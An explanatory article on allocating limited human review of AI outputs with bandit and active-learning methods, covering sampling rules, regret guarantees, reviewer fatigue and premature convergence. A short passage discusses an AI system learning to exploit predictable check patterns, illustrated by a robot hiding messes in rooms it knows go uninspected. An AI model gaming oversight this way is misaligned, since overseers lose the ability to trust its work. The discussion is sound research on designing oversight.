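# Allocating scarce human oversight with bandit and active learning methods

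## The problem of deciding what people should check

Allocating human oversight means choosing which of an AI system's outputs people will check when the system produces far more than they can read. Bandit methods and active learning are two families of algorithms that make this choice while learning from the results of earlier checks. Statisticians developed bandit methods to run medical trials and other experiments with less waste, and machine-learning researchers developed active learning to reduce the amount of human labeling. Researchers now apply both to the output of large language models.

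Suppose a company's AI assistant writes 100,000 answers a day and human reviewers can read 500 of them. The review budget is the number of items, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle in a given period, which here is 500 answers a day. Each reading produces a label, a human verdict on the item, such as "faulty" or "sound", a grade, or a choice of the better of two answers. The allocation rule is the procedure that decides which answers people review. It could be a lottery, a list of the answers that customers complained about, or a second AI model that scores all 100,000 and forwards the 500 with the highest scores.

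A budget of half a percent is tight even by research standards. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested budgets from 5% to 40%. A rule that works well at those levels may not work at 0.5%.

The second AI model costs much less than human review. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses example prices of $0.01 for an AI judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. At those prices, the company could score its whole day's output for $1,000, while human review would cost $20,000. The real gap is probably wider, since $0.20 covers only 36 seconds of work by a reviewer who earns $20 an hour. But the AI judge's scores can be consistently too high or too low, so someone still has to decide which outputs people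 should review.

Making that decision day after day comes close to a bandit problem, in which one chooses repeatedly among options and learns their rewards only by trying them. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines. In the company's case, the machines are categories of answers, and a reward is a fault caught. Suppose 50 checks of refund answers turned up six faults, and five checks of medical answers turned up none. Going back to refunds is exploitation, which means checking where one already expects faults. Sending reviewers to the medical answers is exploration, which means checking items to learn about them. There is reason to explore here, because even if medical answers had the same 12% fault rate as refunds, five checks would find no faults about half the time. Exploration and exploitation compete because the learner observes only the reward of the action it chose,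 as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) sets out. Regret measures how much worse a rule does than the best rule that knew the facts in advance.

Active learning instead requests labels for the items expected to improve the model most, and trains it on those labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels sorted 70% of the remaining points correctly. With 30 labels requested near the boundary between the clusters, where the classifier was least sure, it sorted 90% correctly.

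### Three aims that call for different checks

People check AI outputs to catch faults now, to estimate how common faults are, or to improve a model by training it on the resulting labels. A rule for choosing which outputs to check can suit one of these aims and serve the others badly, as an example with eight answers shows. A classifier has estimated the probability that each answer is faulty, and the reviewer has time to check only two.

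| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a fault | 95% | 90% | 55% | 48% | 10% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

To catch faults, the reviewer reads A and B and can expect to find 1.85 faults. C and D are better for training the classifier, because the verdicts on A and B will almost certainly confirm what it already predicts. To estimate the fault rate, the reviewer should draw two answers at random. Some answers may be more likely to be drawn than others, as long as someone records each answer's chance of being picked, called its selection probability. If the scores are right, about 39% of the pool is faulty, but a reviewer who read A and B and treated them as typical would put the figure above 90%.

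The lottery catches only 0.78 faults on average, but it is the only one of these methods that ever selects H for checking. If the classifier cannot detect the kind of fault that H contains, the other two methods will not correct that.

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes the problem with random checks. If 1 text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no members of that class. For the company, the same rate means 100 faulty answers among 100,000, and a 61% chance that 500 random readings miss every one. Such a day would catch no faults, but it would still help estimate the fault rate, because 500 clean readings support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6%.

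Lewis and Gale then compared random sampling with two other ways of choosing which of 319,463 news headlines to label when training classifiers to recognize ten rare topics. Relevance sampling picked the headlines most likely to belong to the topic, and uncertainty sampling picked those whose classification was least certain. With about 1,000 labels, uncertainty sampling produced a better classifier than relevance sampling on all ten topics. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same quality.

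That last figure overstates the method's advantage. On six of the ten topics, the classifier did worse with the full stock of labels than with 999 chosen ones, so, as Lewis and Gale acknowledge, their training procedure used large samples poorly. Every run also began with three headlines that the researchers already knew belonged to the topic, and a team looking for a fault that nobody has seen yet has no such examples. The ranking of the methods still looks solid for training, but Lewis and Gale warned that evaluating the finished classifier from a non-random sample would need new methods.

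Reviewing the riskiest answers first may be the wrong plan, even when the goal is to catch faults. Park and colleagues rank answers by r × c × h / q, where r is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, c is how readily someone can correct it, h is how much the error matters and q is the cost of reviewing it. They built 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula left nearly the same share of wrong answers unread, about 60%, which is the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But the risk ranking reached about 43 errors that the available evidence could fix, while the full formula reached about 102. The researchers planted the errors and used fixed rules to decide which ones counted as fixable, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen in live review. In the run that they broke down by error type,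 the formula selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because those are hard to correct.

Estimating quantities calls for a different allocation of labels from catching faults. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that must estimate many quantities from one shared budget. The best plan gives each quantity labels in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is its importance, c is the cost of a label and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, assuming A is known. Across the 68 survey questions in their data, A ran from 0.024 to 0.239. At equal importance and cost, the question with the highest A should therefore get about three times as many labels as the one with the lowest. The formula gives no weight to finding faults. A category in which every answer is faulty has no variation,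 so it needs hardly any labels for estimation, while a team trying to catch faults would spend its whole budget there.

### How review differs from the textbook bandit

A reviewer who skips an answer gets no feedback on that choice, unlike a gambler, who sees a payoff from whichever of two machines he plays. The harm from a missed fault may never come to light. Theorists call this situation "apple tasting". In the version analyzed in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), a worker in a packing plant judges apples by their looks and can learn whether one is bad only by biting into it, which makes it unsellable. Grant and Leslie see the same structure in factory quality control and in credit card fraud, where the company learns the truth right away only about the transactions it investigates.

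In their cost model, checking a sound item costs 1, checking a faulty item costs k, and missing a faulty item costs m. If an item is faulty with probability p, checking it costs (1 − p) + kp on average and skipping it costs mp, so checking has the lower expected cost when p is greater than 1/(1 + m − k). With m = 20 and k = 1, this threshold is 5%. But p is unknown, and it can be estimated only from items that someone has checked. If the estimate for a type of answer is 3% when the true rate is 30%, a rule using this threshold stops checking that type, so no new evidence can correct the estimate.

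Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied the same lack of feedback in lending, bail and hiring, where a rejected applicant leaves no outcome to observe. A decision-maker who discounts the future can do best by permanently ceasing to accept applicants once the record looks bad enough. One who cares about the long-run average should keep some chance of accepting, whatever the record so far. Accepting an applicant corresponds to checking an item in review. Review still falls partly within bandit theory, since Grant and Leslie note that rescaling the losses turns their problem into a bandit with two options, one of which is uninformative. The topic is still open, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) examines a learner that also chooses the order in which it takes the items.

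Verdicts also arrive late. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes the standard model, in which each response arrives before the next decision. A reviewer's verdict may arrive after the assistant has written another 100,000 answers, and the rule has had to choose again in the meantime.

Human labels are also noisy. Ye and colleagues point out that they vary between labelers, and even when the same labeler judges an answer again, so the company has to average several labels per answer. With three labels per answer, it could check only 166 answers a day instead of 500.

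The items may also come from someone who wants to avoid the check. A card thief who notices that nobody investigates small purchases will make small purchases, whereas a slot machine does not change its payoffs in response to a gambler's habits. An AI system in training could learn to exploit a pattern of checks in a similar way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives a fairly hopeful example. A cleaning robot's true reward is a person's detailed inspection, which happens rarely, so the rest of the time the robot relies on easily collected signals such as whether the user looks pleased. Hiding a mess under the rug would break the link between these signals and the true reward, so the robot would gain by keeping its work visible. This argument seems to require inspections that the robot cannot predict, because a robot that knew which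 rooms would be inspected could clean those and hide the mess in the others.

Some AI agents request a person's attention themselves. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents working in parallel for one person, who is only occasionally available and answers at most one question at a time. They prove that no policy that considers each agent's task separately is optimal, because the right question to answer next depends on all the others in the queue. The usual design, in which a model scores each item separately and people review the items in order of score, may be suboptimal for the same reason.

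### Training a language model from pairwise preferences

Developers often collect labels as comparisons, since most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one. *reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight*, a LessWrong essay, describes the first step, in which an evaluator sees a model's answers to a prompt and chooses the best. The developers then fit a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs in place of a person. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores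 them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

Each human choice and each mistake in the reward model affects how the model learns from many answers that no person will read. Active preference learning is active learning in which each label records which of two outputs a person prefers, and the allocation rule determines which pairs to show. A pair whose scores are far apart usually provides little information, because the evaluator will nearly always pick the higher-scoring output. Pairs in which either output is about equally likely to be chosen are more promising, but if the two are equally good, the evaluator's choice is random and asking again will not help.

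### Origins

The biostatistician William Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933, for two medical treatments with unknown success rates. He argued for acting early, writing that "there can be no objection to the use of data, however meagre" (quoted by Jacko). *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recounts how Thompson calculated the probability that one treatment is better than the other, given the results so far. If the first treatment has cured three of four patients and the second has cured one of four, and nothing else is known, the probability that the first is better is about 90%. A trial can then give the next patient the first treatment with a 90% chance, and update that chance as results come in.

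Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, came to the problem partly from factory inspection, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. Engineers had learned to take a small first sample from a lot and draw a second only if the first was inconclusive. Robbins considered two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar paid for every head. Picking a coin at random and staying with it can lose up to 50 cents a toss compared with knowing the better coin. Staying after heads and switching after tails loses at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. Robbins also proposed tossing each coin at preset turns, which become ever rarer but never stop, and otherwise tossing the coin with the better record. This rule's average loss per toss shrinks to zero. Without the preset turns, a good coin with an unlucky start might never be tossed again.

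In the same lecture, Robbins treats estimation as a separate problem. To estimate the difference between two populations, he splits the sample in proportion to their standard deviations, regardless of which has the higher mean. The name "two-armed bandit" came later, in a 1956 paper.

Active learning developed in computer science, where some early methods had the learner generate examples for a person to label. Settles reports that when this was tried with handwritten characters, many of the generated images contained no symbol a person could recognize. Choosing from a pool of real items, as Lewis and Gale did, avoids this problem, as does deciding whether to request a label for each real item as it arrives in a stream.

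*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* linked this problem to AI safety by listing "scalable oversight" among its open problems. The real goal might be for users to be happy with a result after examining it closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, adds that people struggle to judge complex work such as long programs at all. A better allocation rule helps when reviewers' time is scarce, but it does little for a reviewer who reads the code and cannot see the bug. To reduce the time needed, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed training agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of attempts, and described the version in which the agent requests the reward where it would learn most as the most interesting. Its suggested first experiment was to show the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task,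 such as balancing a pole on a cart, and see whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time.

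## What theory says about choosing items for review

Suppose the company sorts its assistant's answers into three streams. Reviewers have found 40 faults in 400 checks of stream X, 8 in 400 checks of stream Y, and none in 5 checks of stream Z. X looks like the best place to find more faults, but five clean checks are weak evidence that Z has a lower fault rate. The rules for catching faults differ mostly in how they treat Z.

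### Rules for catching faults

Greedy choice sends the next check to the stream with the highest observed fault rate, s/n, where s is the number of faults found and n is the number of checks. Here, that stream is X, at 10%. The rule will keep choosing X as long as X's rate stays above Y's 2%, and Z's observed rate will stay at zero because nobody checks Z. Greedy choice makes sense for a team that wants to find faults now and already has good estimates for every stream.

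The result also depends on how one estimates a fault rate from five checks. A uniform prior treats every fault rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first check. With this prior, the expected fault rate after finding s faults in n checks is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 10.2% for X and 14.3% for Z, so a greedy rule that used these estimates would pick Z. With so few checks, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and a team that has never seen a stream with more than 3% faults should probably use one that gives more weight to low fault rates.

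Greedy choice with a random share, or ε-greedy, follows the greedy rule most of the time but picks a stream at random with probability ε. If ε is 10%, then out of 500 checks a day about 17 go to Y, 17 go to Z and the rest go to X. The checks on Y are mostly wasted, since its rate is already estimated at near 2% from 400 earlier checks. But every stream keeps a known selection probability above zero, so the same checks can also be used to estimate fault rates.

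Upper confidence bound rules concentrate exploration where the evidence is thin. They follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes this as collecting the states of the world that are consistent with the data, then acting as if the most favorable of them were true. When the goal is to find faults, the most favorable state is the one with the most faults. Under the uniform prior, there is a 5% chance that Z's fault rate is above 39% and a 5% chance that X's is above 13%, so a rule that ranks streams by their 95th percentile picks Z.

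The simplest standard version, UCB1, needs no prior. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets out, it tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

s/n + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of checks so far. A stream can score high because it has yielded many faults or because it has had few checks, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that either is a good reason to choose it. In the example Z scores 1.64, which is higher than any possible fault rate, so the formula is very generous to streams with little data. UCB1 would need about 165 more clean checks of Z before it went back to X, while the percentile rule would need about 16.

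Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed for medical trials, draws a fault rate for each stream at random, with probability proportional to how well that rate fits the data. It then checks the stream with the highest draw. With the uniform prior, the chance that Z's draw exceeds a rate p is (1 − p)⁶, which is 52% at X's expected rate of 10.2%. Z therefore gets slightly more than half of the checks and X gets nearly all the others. If the next 16 checks of Z also find no faults, Z's share drops to about 10%.

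| Rule | How it scores a stream | X | Y | Z | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | s/n | 10% | 2% | 0% | X |
| ε-greedy, ε = 10% | s/n, with some random picks | 10% | 2% | 0% | X 93%, Y 3%, Z 3% |
| 95th percentile | upper end of the plausible rates | 13% | 4% | 39% | Z |
| UCB1 | s/n + √(2 ln t / n) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.64 | Z |
| Thompson sampling | one random plausible rate | varies | varies | varies | Z 53%, X 47% |

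Thompson sampling has a practical advantage when verdicts arrive late. If the company has to pick all 500 answers in the morning, greedy choice takes all of them from X, and the percentile rule takes all of them from Z. Thompson sampling takes about 260 from Z and 240 from X, because it makes a new draw for each check.

### Rules for improving a model

When labels will train a classifier or a reward model, what counts is how much each verdict will change the model. Uncertainty sampling requests a label for the item with the highest entropy,

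H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts and p is the model's probability for each. For a verdict of "faulty" or "sound", entropy is 1 bit when the model gives 50% to each and 0.29 bits when it gives 95% to one of them.

Some entropy remains however many labels people give, as with a joke that half of all reviewers find offensive. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky) builds on Bayesian Active Learning with Disagreement (BALD), a method that removes this part of the entropy. BALD takes many versions of the model, all consistent with the labels so far, and computes the entropy of their average prediction. It then subtracts the average of their separate entropies. If every version gives the joke a 50% chance of being offensive, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the versions give another item 95% and the other half give it 5%, the average is again 50%, but the score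 is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two items as equally worth labeling.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use disagreement to choose pairs of outputs, in a rule they call infomax. For each prompt, the language model writes N candidate answers, and an ensemble of M reward models scores all of them. In their setup, a single network with an extra random input supplies the whole ensemble. For every pair of answers, each reward model gives a probability P that a person would prefer the first answer. The rule then shows people the pair with the highest variance,

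σ² = Σ(P − P̄)² / (M − 1),

where P̄ is the ensemble's average. If four reward models give 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, the variance is 0.17. If all four give 50%, it is zero.

Infomax tries to learn as much as possible about the scores, even when that doesn't help to find good answers, so it can use labels to work out which of two bad answers is worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also describe double Thompson sampling, which looks for the best answers. It draws a reward model from the ensemble and takes the answer with the highest score, then repeats this to get a second answer. If the two answers are the same, it redraws the second model, and after a set number of failures it picks the second answer at random. A person will almost never see an answer that no reward model rates highly.

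A third possible aim is a reward model that identifies the better answer in every pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes a simple rule for this. For each pair, the gap between the two answers' scores is estimated with a confidence interval of plus or minus D. The rule selects the pair with the largest value of D minus the size of the estimated gap, which is how much D must shrink before the interval excludes zero. Three invented pairs show how this rule differs from the alternatives.

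| Pair | Estimated gap | D | D minus the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule that targets the widest interval selects pair 1 for review, even though its interval, 1 to 5, is entirely above zero. A rule that targets the smallest gap selects pair 3, which has little uncertainty left to remove. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2.

### Splitting labels to estimate fault rates

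To estimate the fault rates of two streams with N labels, one can minimize the summed error

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, with n₁ + n₂ = N,

where σ² is the variance of the verdicts in a stream and n is the number of labels it gets. One more label in the first stream cuts the error by about σ₁²/n₁², and one more in the second cuts it by about σ₂²/n₂². If these amounts differed, moving a label from one stream to the other would reduce the total, so at the best split they are equal. It follows that σ₁/n₁ = σ₂/n₂, which means that each stream should get labels in proportion to the square root of its variance. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, and the argument works for any number of streams. Ye and colleagues' formula, √(wA/c), is the same rule with importance and cost added.

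For a verdict of "faulty" or "sound", the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fault rate. A stream with about 4% faults has a variance of 0.04, and one with 20% faults has a variance of 0.16. The rule divides labels in proportion to the square roots, 0.2 and 0.4, so with 300 labels the first stream gets 100 and the second gets 200. The summed error is 0.04/100 + 0.16/200 = 0.00120, against 0.00133 for an even split. The gain is modest, since an even split would need 333 labels to reach the same precision. With two streams, the rule can never save more than half the labels.

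If the company wants a single fault rate for all its output, it should first multiply each stream's square root by that stream's share of the output. A large stream then gets more labels than a small one with the same fault rate.

The formula requires variances that nobody knows at the start. Z's five clean checks give an estimated variance of zero, so a team using this estimate would never label Z again. Adaptive versions, some of which also use AI predictions, update the variance estimates as labels come in, and they need a minimum number of labels in every stream.

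### What the regret guarantees promise

A regret guarantee limits how many more faults a rule will miss on average, over T checks, than if every check went to the most faulty stream. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts ε-greedy, whose regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), with upper confidence bound rules, whose regret grows in proportion to √T. At the company's 182,500 checks a year, T^(2/3) is about 3,200 and √T is about 430. Both figures leave out constants, so only the difference in growth means much. No rule can beat √T growth in the worst case. ε-greedy achieves T^(2/3) growth only if ε shrinks as checks accumulate, because if a fixed share of checks is random, those checks continue to miss extra faults every day.

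These results assume that each stream's fault rate stays the same, that each verdict arrives before the next choice, and that no stream runs out of items. A new version of the assistant could suddenly change the fault rates.

They also assume that every choice produces a verdict, unlike in apple tasting, where skipping an item teaches nothing. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, in *Online Decision Mediation*, study an assistant that can accept a junior doctor's diagnosis, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor. Only the senior doctor's answer provides any feedback. Optimism backfires here, because an optimistic view of the first two options makes asking look less worthwhile. Jarrett and colleagues instead discount the cost of asking, from k to

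k × (1 − κ·g(I)),

where I is the information the answer is expected to provide (the same quantity that BALD uses), g is an increasing function and κ sets the size of the discount. The discount fades as the model improves and there is less to learn. In tests on six datasets with simulated human errors, this rule had consistently lower regret than the alternatives. Its advantage shrank when the expert's own answers were noisy.

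Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, prove a strong guarantee for a similar choice. A system must label each incoming query by either calling an expert at a cost or guessing, and it never learns whether a guess was right. Each query is a point in d-dimensional space, in practice a list of d numbers that a language model computes from the text. Réveillard and colleagues assume that the points with the same correct label form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

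One rule draws the smallest convex shape around the queries to which the expert has given the same label. If a new query falls inside one of these shapes, it gets that label, and otherwise it goes to the expert. Since each shape lies within the true region for its label, the rule never assigns a wrong label, and its regret comes only from calls to the expert. In one dimension, the expected number of calls is at most 2N ln(T + 1), where N is the number of labels and T is the number of queries. With two labels and 100,000 queries, the expert would answer at most about 46 on average. No other rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

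In d dimensions the bound grows as (log T)^d, and the savings begin only when the number of queries is exponential in d. The smallest text representation in the experiments had 784 dimensions, so no company will ever have enough queries for this guarantee to help. For practical use, Réveillard and colleagues loosen the rule so that it guesses when a query is much closer to one shape than to any other. They have no regret bound for this version. It had the lowest regret of four methods on Quora questions sorted into 1,103 groups, where a right guess earned 1 point, a call lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. But the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results and started the system with one labeled example from each group.

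The guarantee also requires that queries arrive at random. An opponent could choose each query to fall near the part of a boundary the system had not yet located, forcing the system to call the expert nearly every time or keep making mistakes. Any rule would then have regret proportional to T.

Measuring performance by regret assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Suppose each unchecked action by an AI agent carries a 0.01% chance of irreversible catastrophe. The average loss per action is tiny, but the chance of getting through 100,000 actions without a catastrophe is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore measure success by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of its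 steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

They also give conditions under which limited help is enough. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be almost as safe in similar situations. Then both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the total added risk go to zero as the number of steps grows. The result is encouraging, but it would be hard to confirm in advance that an AI agent working somewhere new meets these conditions.

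### How many labels a model needs

Label complexity is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Suppose each answer has a score between 0 and 1, and every answer above some unknown cutoff is faulty. Locating the cutoff to within ε takes about 1/ε labels if the answers are chosen at random. A learner that chooses which answers to have labeled can pick one in the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the cutoff, and repeat, which takes only log₂(1/ε) labels. For a precision of 0.001, this means 10 labels instead of about 1,000.

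A single wrong verdict would send this search into the wrong half of the range. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that most guarantees of such large savings depend on low noise and simple classes of models. Zhu's algorithm achieves exponential savings without the low-noise assumption by letting the classifier abstain on uncertain items at a controlled penalty. If those items then go to a person, though, reviewing them offsets some of the savings.

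Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves a weaker but much more general result. For every class of models, even one that contains no perfect model, the best active method needs fewer labels than learning from random examples. It multiplies the leading term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the best model's error rate, so the advantage is greatest when that model is very accurate. The leading term dominates when the target is very precise, so it may be a poor guide to what a team gains from its first few hundred labels.

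Zhao and Jun's guarantee for preference learning depends on how hard the particular pairs are. Its central quantity is

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of V/g²,

where λ is the share of labels given to each pair, g is the true score gap of a pair and V is the variance of its estimated gap under λ, scaled to one label. The pair with the worst ratio determines how many labels the whole job takes. If that pair's gap were half as large, the job would need about four times as many labels. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any reliable method. If no score gap exceeds 3, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, but if gaps can reach 5, the factor is 19.

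The result assumes that the true scores follow a linear formula in features the team already has, and that no pair is exactly tied. Ties seem the more serious problem, because two answers to an easy question are often equally good. As the gap between two scores approaches zero, the required number of labels grows without limit, and the method can keep requesting labels for a pair in which neither answer is better. The algorithm with the guarantee also collects a second set of labels on the pairs it chose during its main phase, because its confidence intervals are valid only when the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels they use. This doubles the human work in that phase.

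The simpler rule, based on D minus the gap, avoids the second set of labels, but Zhao and Jun analyze how many labels it needs only for one family of examples. In these examples, a learner must find the signs of d quantities. All but one have size 1, and the last has a small size ε. A method that narrows all the intervals equally needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it measures the easy quantities as precisely as the hard one. The simpler rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

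### Reviewers who are busy, unwilling or tired

The theory so far assumes that the reviewer answers every request immediately and with constant care. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, drop the assumption that a reviewer is always free. They cite figures from Facebook, which in spring 2023 had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms often send a post to human reviewers when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This rule ignores the length of the queue and can select posts for which a human opinion would change little.

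In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI must judge a post by its type alone, while a human reviewer can see its true harm. Without review, the AI must either keep or remove all posts of a type. Suppose 30% of the posts of some type do 2 units of harm per hour and the other 70% do 1 unit of good. Keeping them all does an average of 0.6 units of harm per post per hour, while removing them all loses an average of 0.7 units of good, so keeping them is better. If a post stays in view for 10 hours, the expected loss from not reviewing it is 6 units. The rule sends the post to review when this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, the post is sent to review if at most five others of its type are waiting. A type whose posts are all slightly harmful never needs review, however close they are to the threshold for removal,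 because the AI can remove them all without error.

Let ℓ be the longest time a post stays in view. Leaving everything to the AI or everything to people gives an average regret at least proportional to ℓ. Lykouris and Weng's rule reduces this to the order of √(Kℓ), where K is the number of types. This version assumes the AI already knows how harm varies within each type.

When the system has to learn from reviews, an optimistic rule alone is not enough, because it includes a review's benefit for the post in question but not the label's benefit for automatic decisions about later posts. Lykouris and Weng add a priority queue for posts whose labels would most improve those decisions, and they limit it to one post at a time so that it doesn't take up all the reviewers' time. Their penalty for delay fits AI agents that wait for approval better than it fits chat answers, which a user reads within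 seconds.

A reviewer may also refuse to label an item. Gao and colleagues consider cases such as an insurance investigator who declines to look into a claim because it seems unlikely to be fraudulent. They multiply the information a label would provide by e(x), the probability that the expert will agree to label item x. An item worth 0.7 bits with a 10% chance of acceptance scores 0.07, and an item worth 0.3 bits with an 80% chance scores 0.24, so the method requests a label for the second item. If the expert is equally likely to accept every request, the rule selects the same items as ordinary BALD.

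Since e(x) is unknown at first, the method has to estimate it from past acceptances and refusals. Gao and colleagues add a term for the information each response would give about the expert's behavior. They also propose an optimistic version, which uses a high estimate of e(x), and a Thompson version, which uses a random draw.

Their experiments charge 1 unit for considering a request and 5 more for labeling the item. At those prices, a request costs 1.5 units on average for the first item and 5 for the second, so the two provide almost the same information per unit spent. The rule doesn't account for refusals costing less than labels, so it may avoid difficult items more than it should. Under all of these versions, items that experts always refuse stay unlabeled, and the model's accuracy on them is unknown.

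Fatigue makes the quality of a review depend on how many came before it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who approves or blocks the actions of an AI coding agent. The reviewer's reliability at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan tried different risk thresholds for review to see which let the fewest dangerous actions through. An automated guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above the threshold to a reviewer, while the others run unchecked. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

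| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two-thirds of them, because harmless actions tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. No human reviewers took part, and one author decided which actions counted as dangerous. The safety levels are probably also too optimistic, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

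The result also seems to depend on the order of the reviews. In Turan's formula, a review affects only later ones, and even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not let more dangerous actions through. Where agents can wait for approval, sorting the queue by risk might therefore work at least as well as sending fewer actions to review, provided the risk scores are good enough to put the dangerous actions near the front.

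## How a rule can stop learning too early

Suppose the company's answers fall into two categories. In category A 10% are faulty and in category B 30% are, but nobody knows this yet. Reviewers check five answers from each, and from then on a greedy rule sends every check to the category with the higher observed fault rate. All five answers from B turn out to be sound with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. At least one of the five from A is faulty with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Both happen together with probability

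0.7⁵ × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 6.9%.

B's observed rate is then zero and A's is at least 20%. More checks will bring A's rate down toward 10%, but never to zero, so reviewers never check B again.

This is premature convergence, in which a rule keeps a wrong estimate because it no longer selects the items that would correct it. With 500 checks a day, the company catches about 50 faults when it could catch 150. The loss doesn't show in its records, because the estimate for A is accurate and the only data on B are five clean checks.

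The 6.9% figure understates the risk. Both samples are clean 9.9% of the time. If the rule then breaks ties at random, A produces the first fault in a quarter of those cases, and the rule stops sampling B then too. That raises the total to 9.4%, and a later unlucky run of clean results from B could raise it further.

A lucky start does much less damage than an unlucky one. If A had started with three faults in five checks and B with one, the rule would have kept checking A only until A's observed rate fell below B's 20%, and would then have switched to B. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes how an option with a lucky start gets more samples, which pull its average toward its true value, while an option with an unlucky start gets few or none, so its average stays too low.

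A larger starting sample helps a lot when faults are common. Starting with 20 checks from each category instead of five cuts the chance of this mistake from 6.9% to 0.07%. But if the true rates were 1% and 3%, 20 checks each would still leave a 9.9% chance, and getting it below 1% would take about 150 each.

Another precaution is to make 5% of checks at random, split evenly between the categories. B then gets 2.5% of all checks, and 30% of those find a fault, so finding B's next fault takes an average of 1/(0.025 × 0.3), or about 133, checks in total, which is roughly a quarter of a day's work. But that fault lifts B's observed rate above 10% only if it comes within B's first four random checks, which happens 76% of the time. Otherwise, it takes more faults to lift the rate above 10%.

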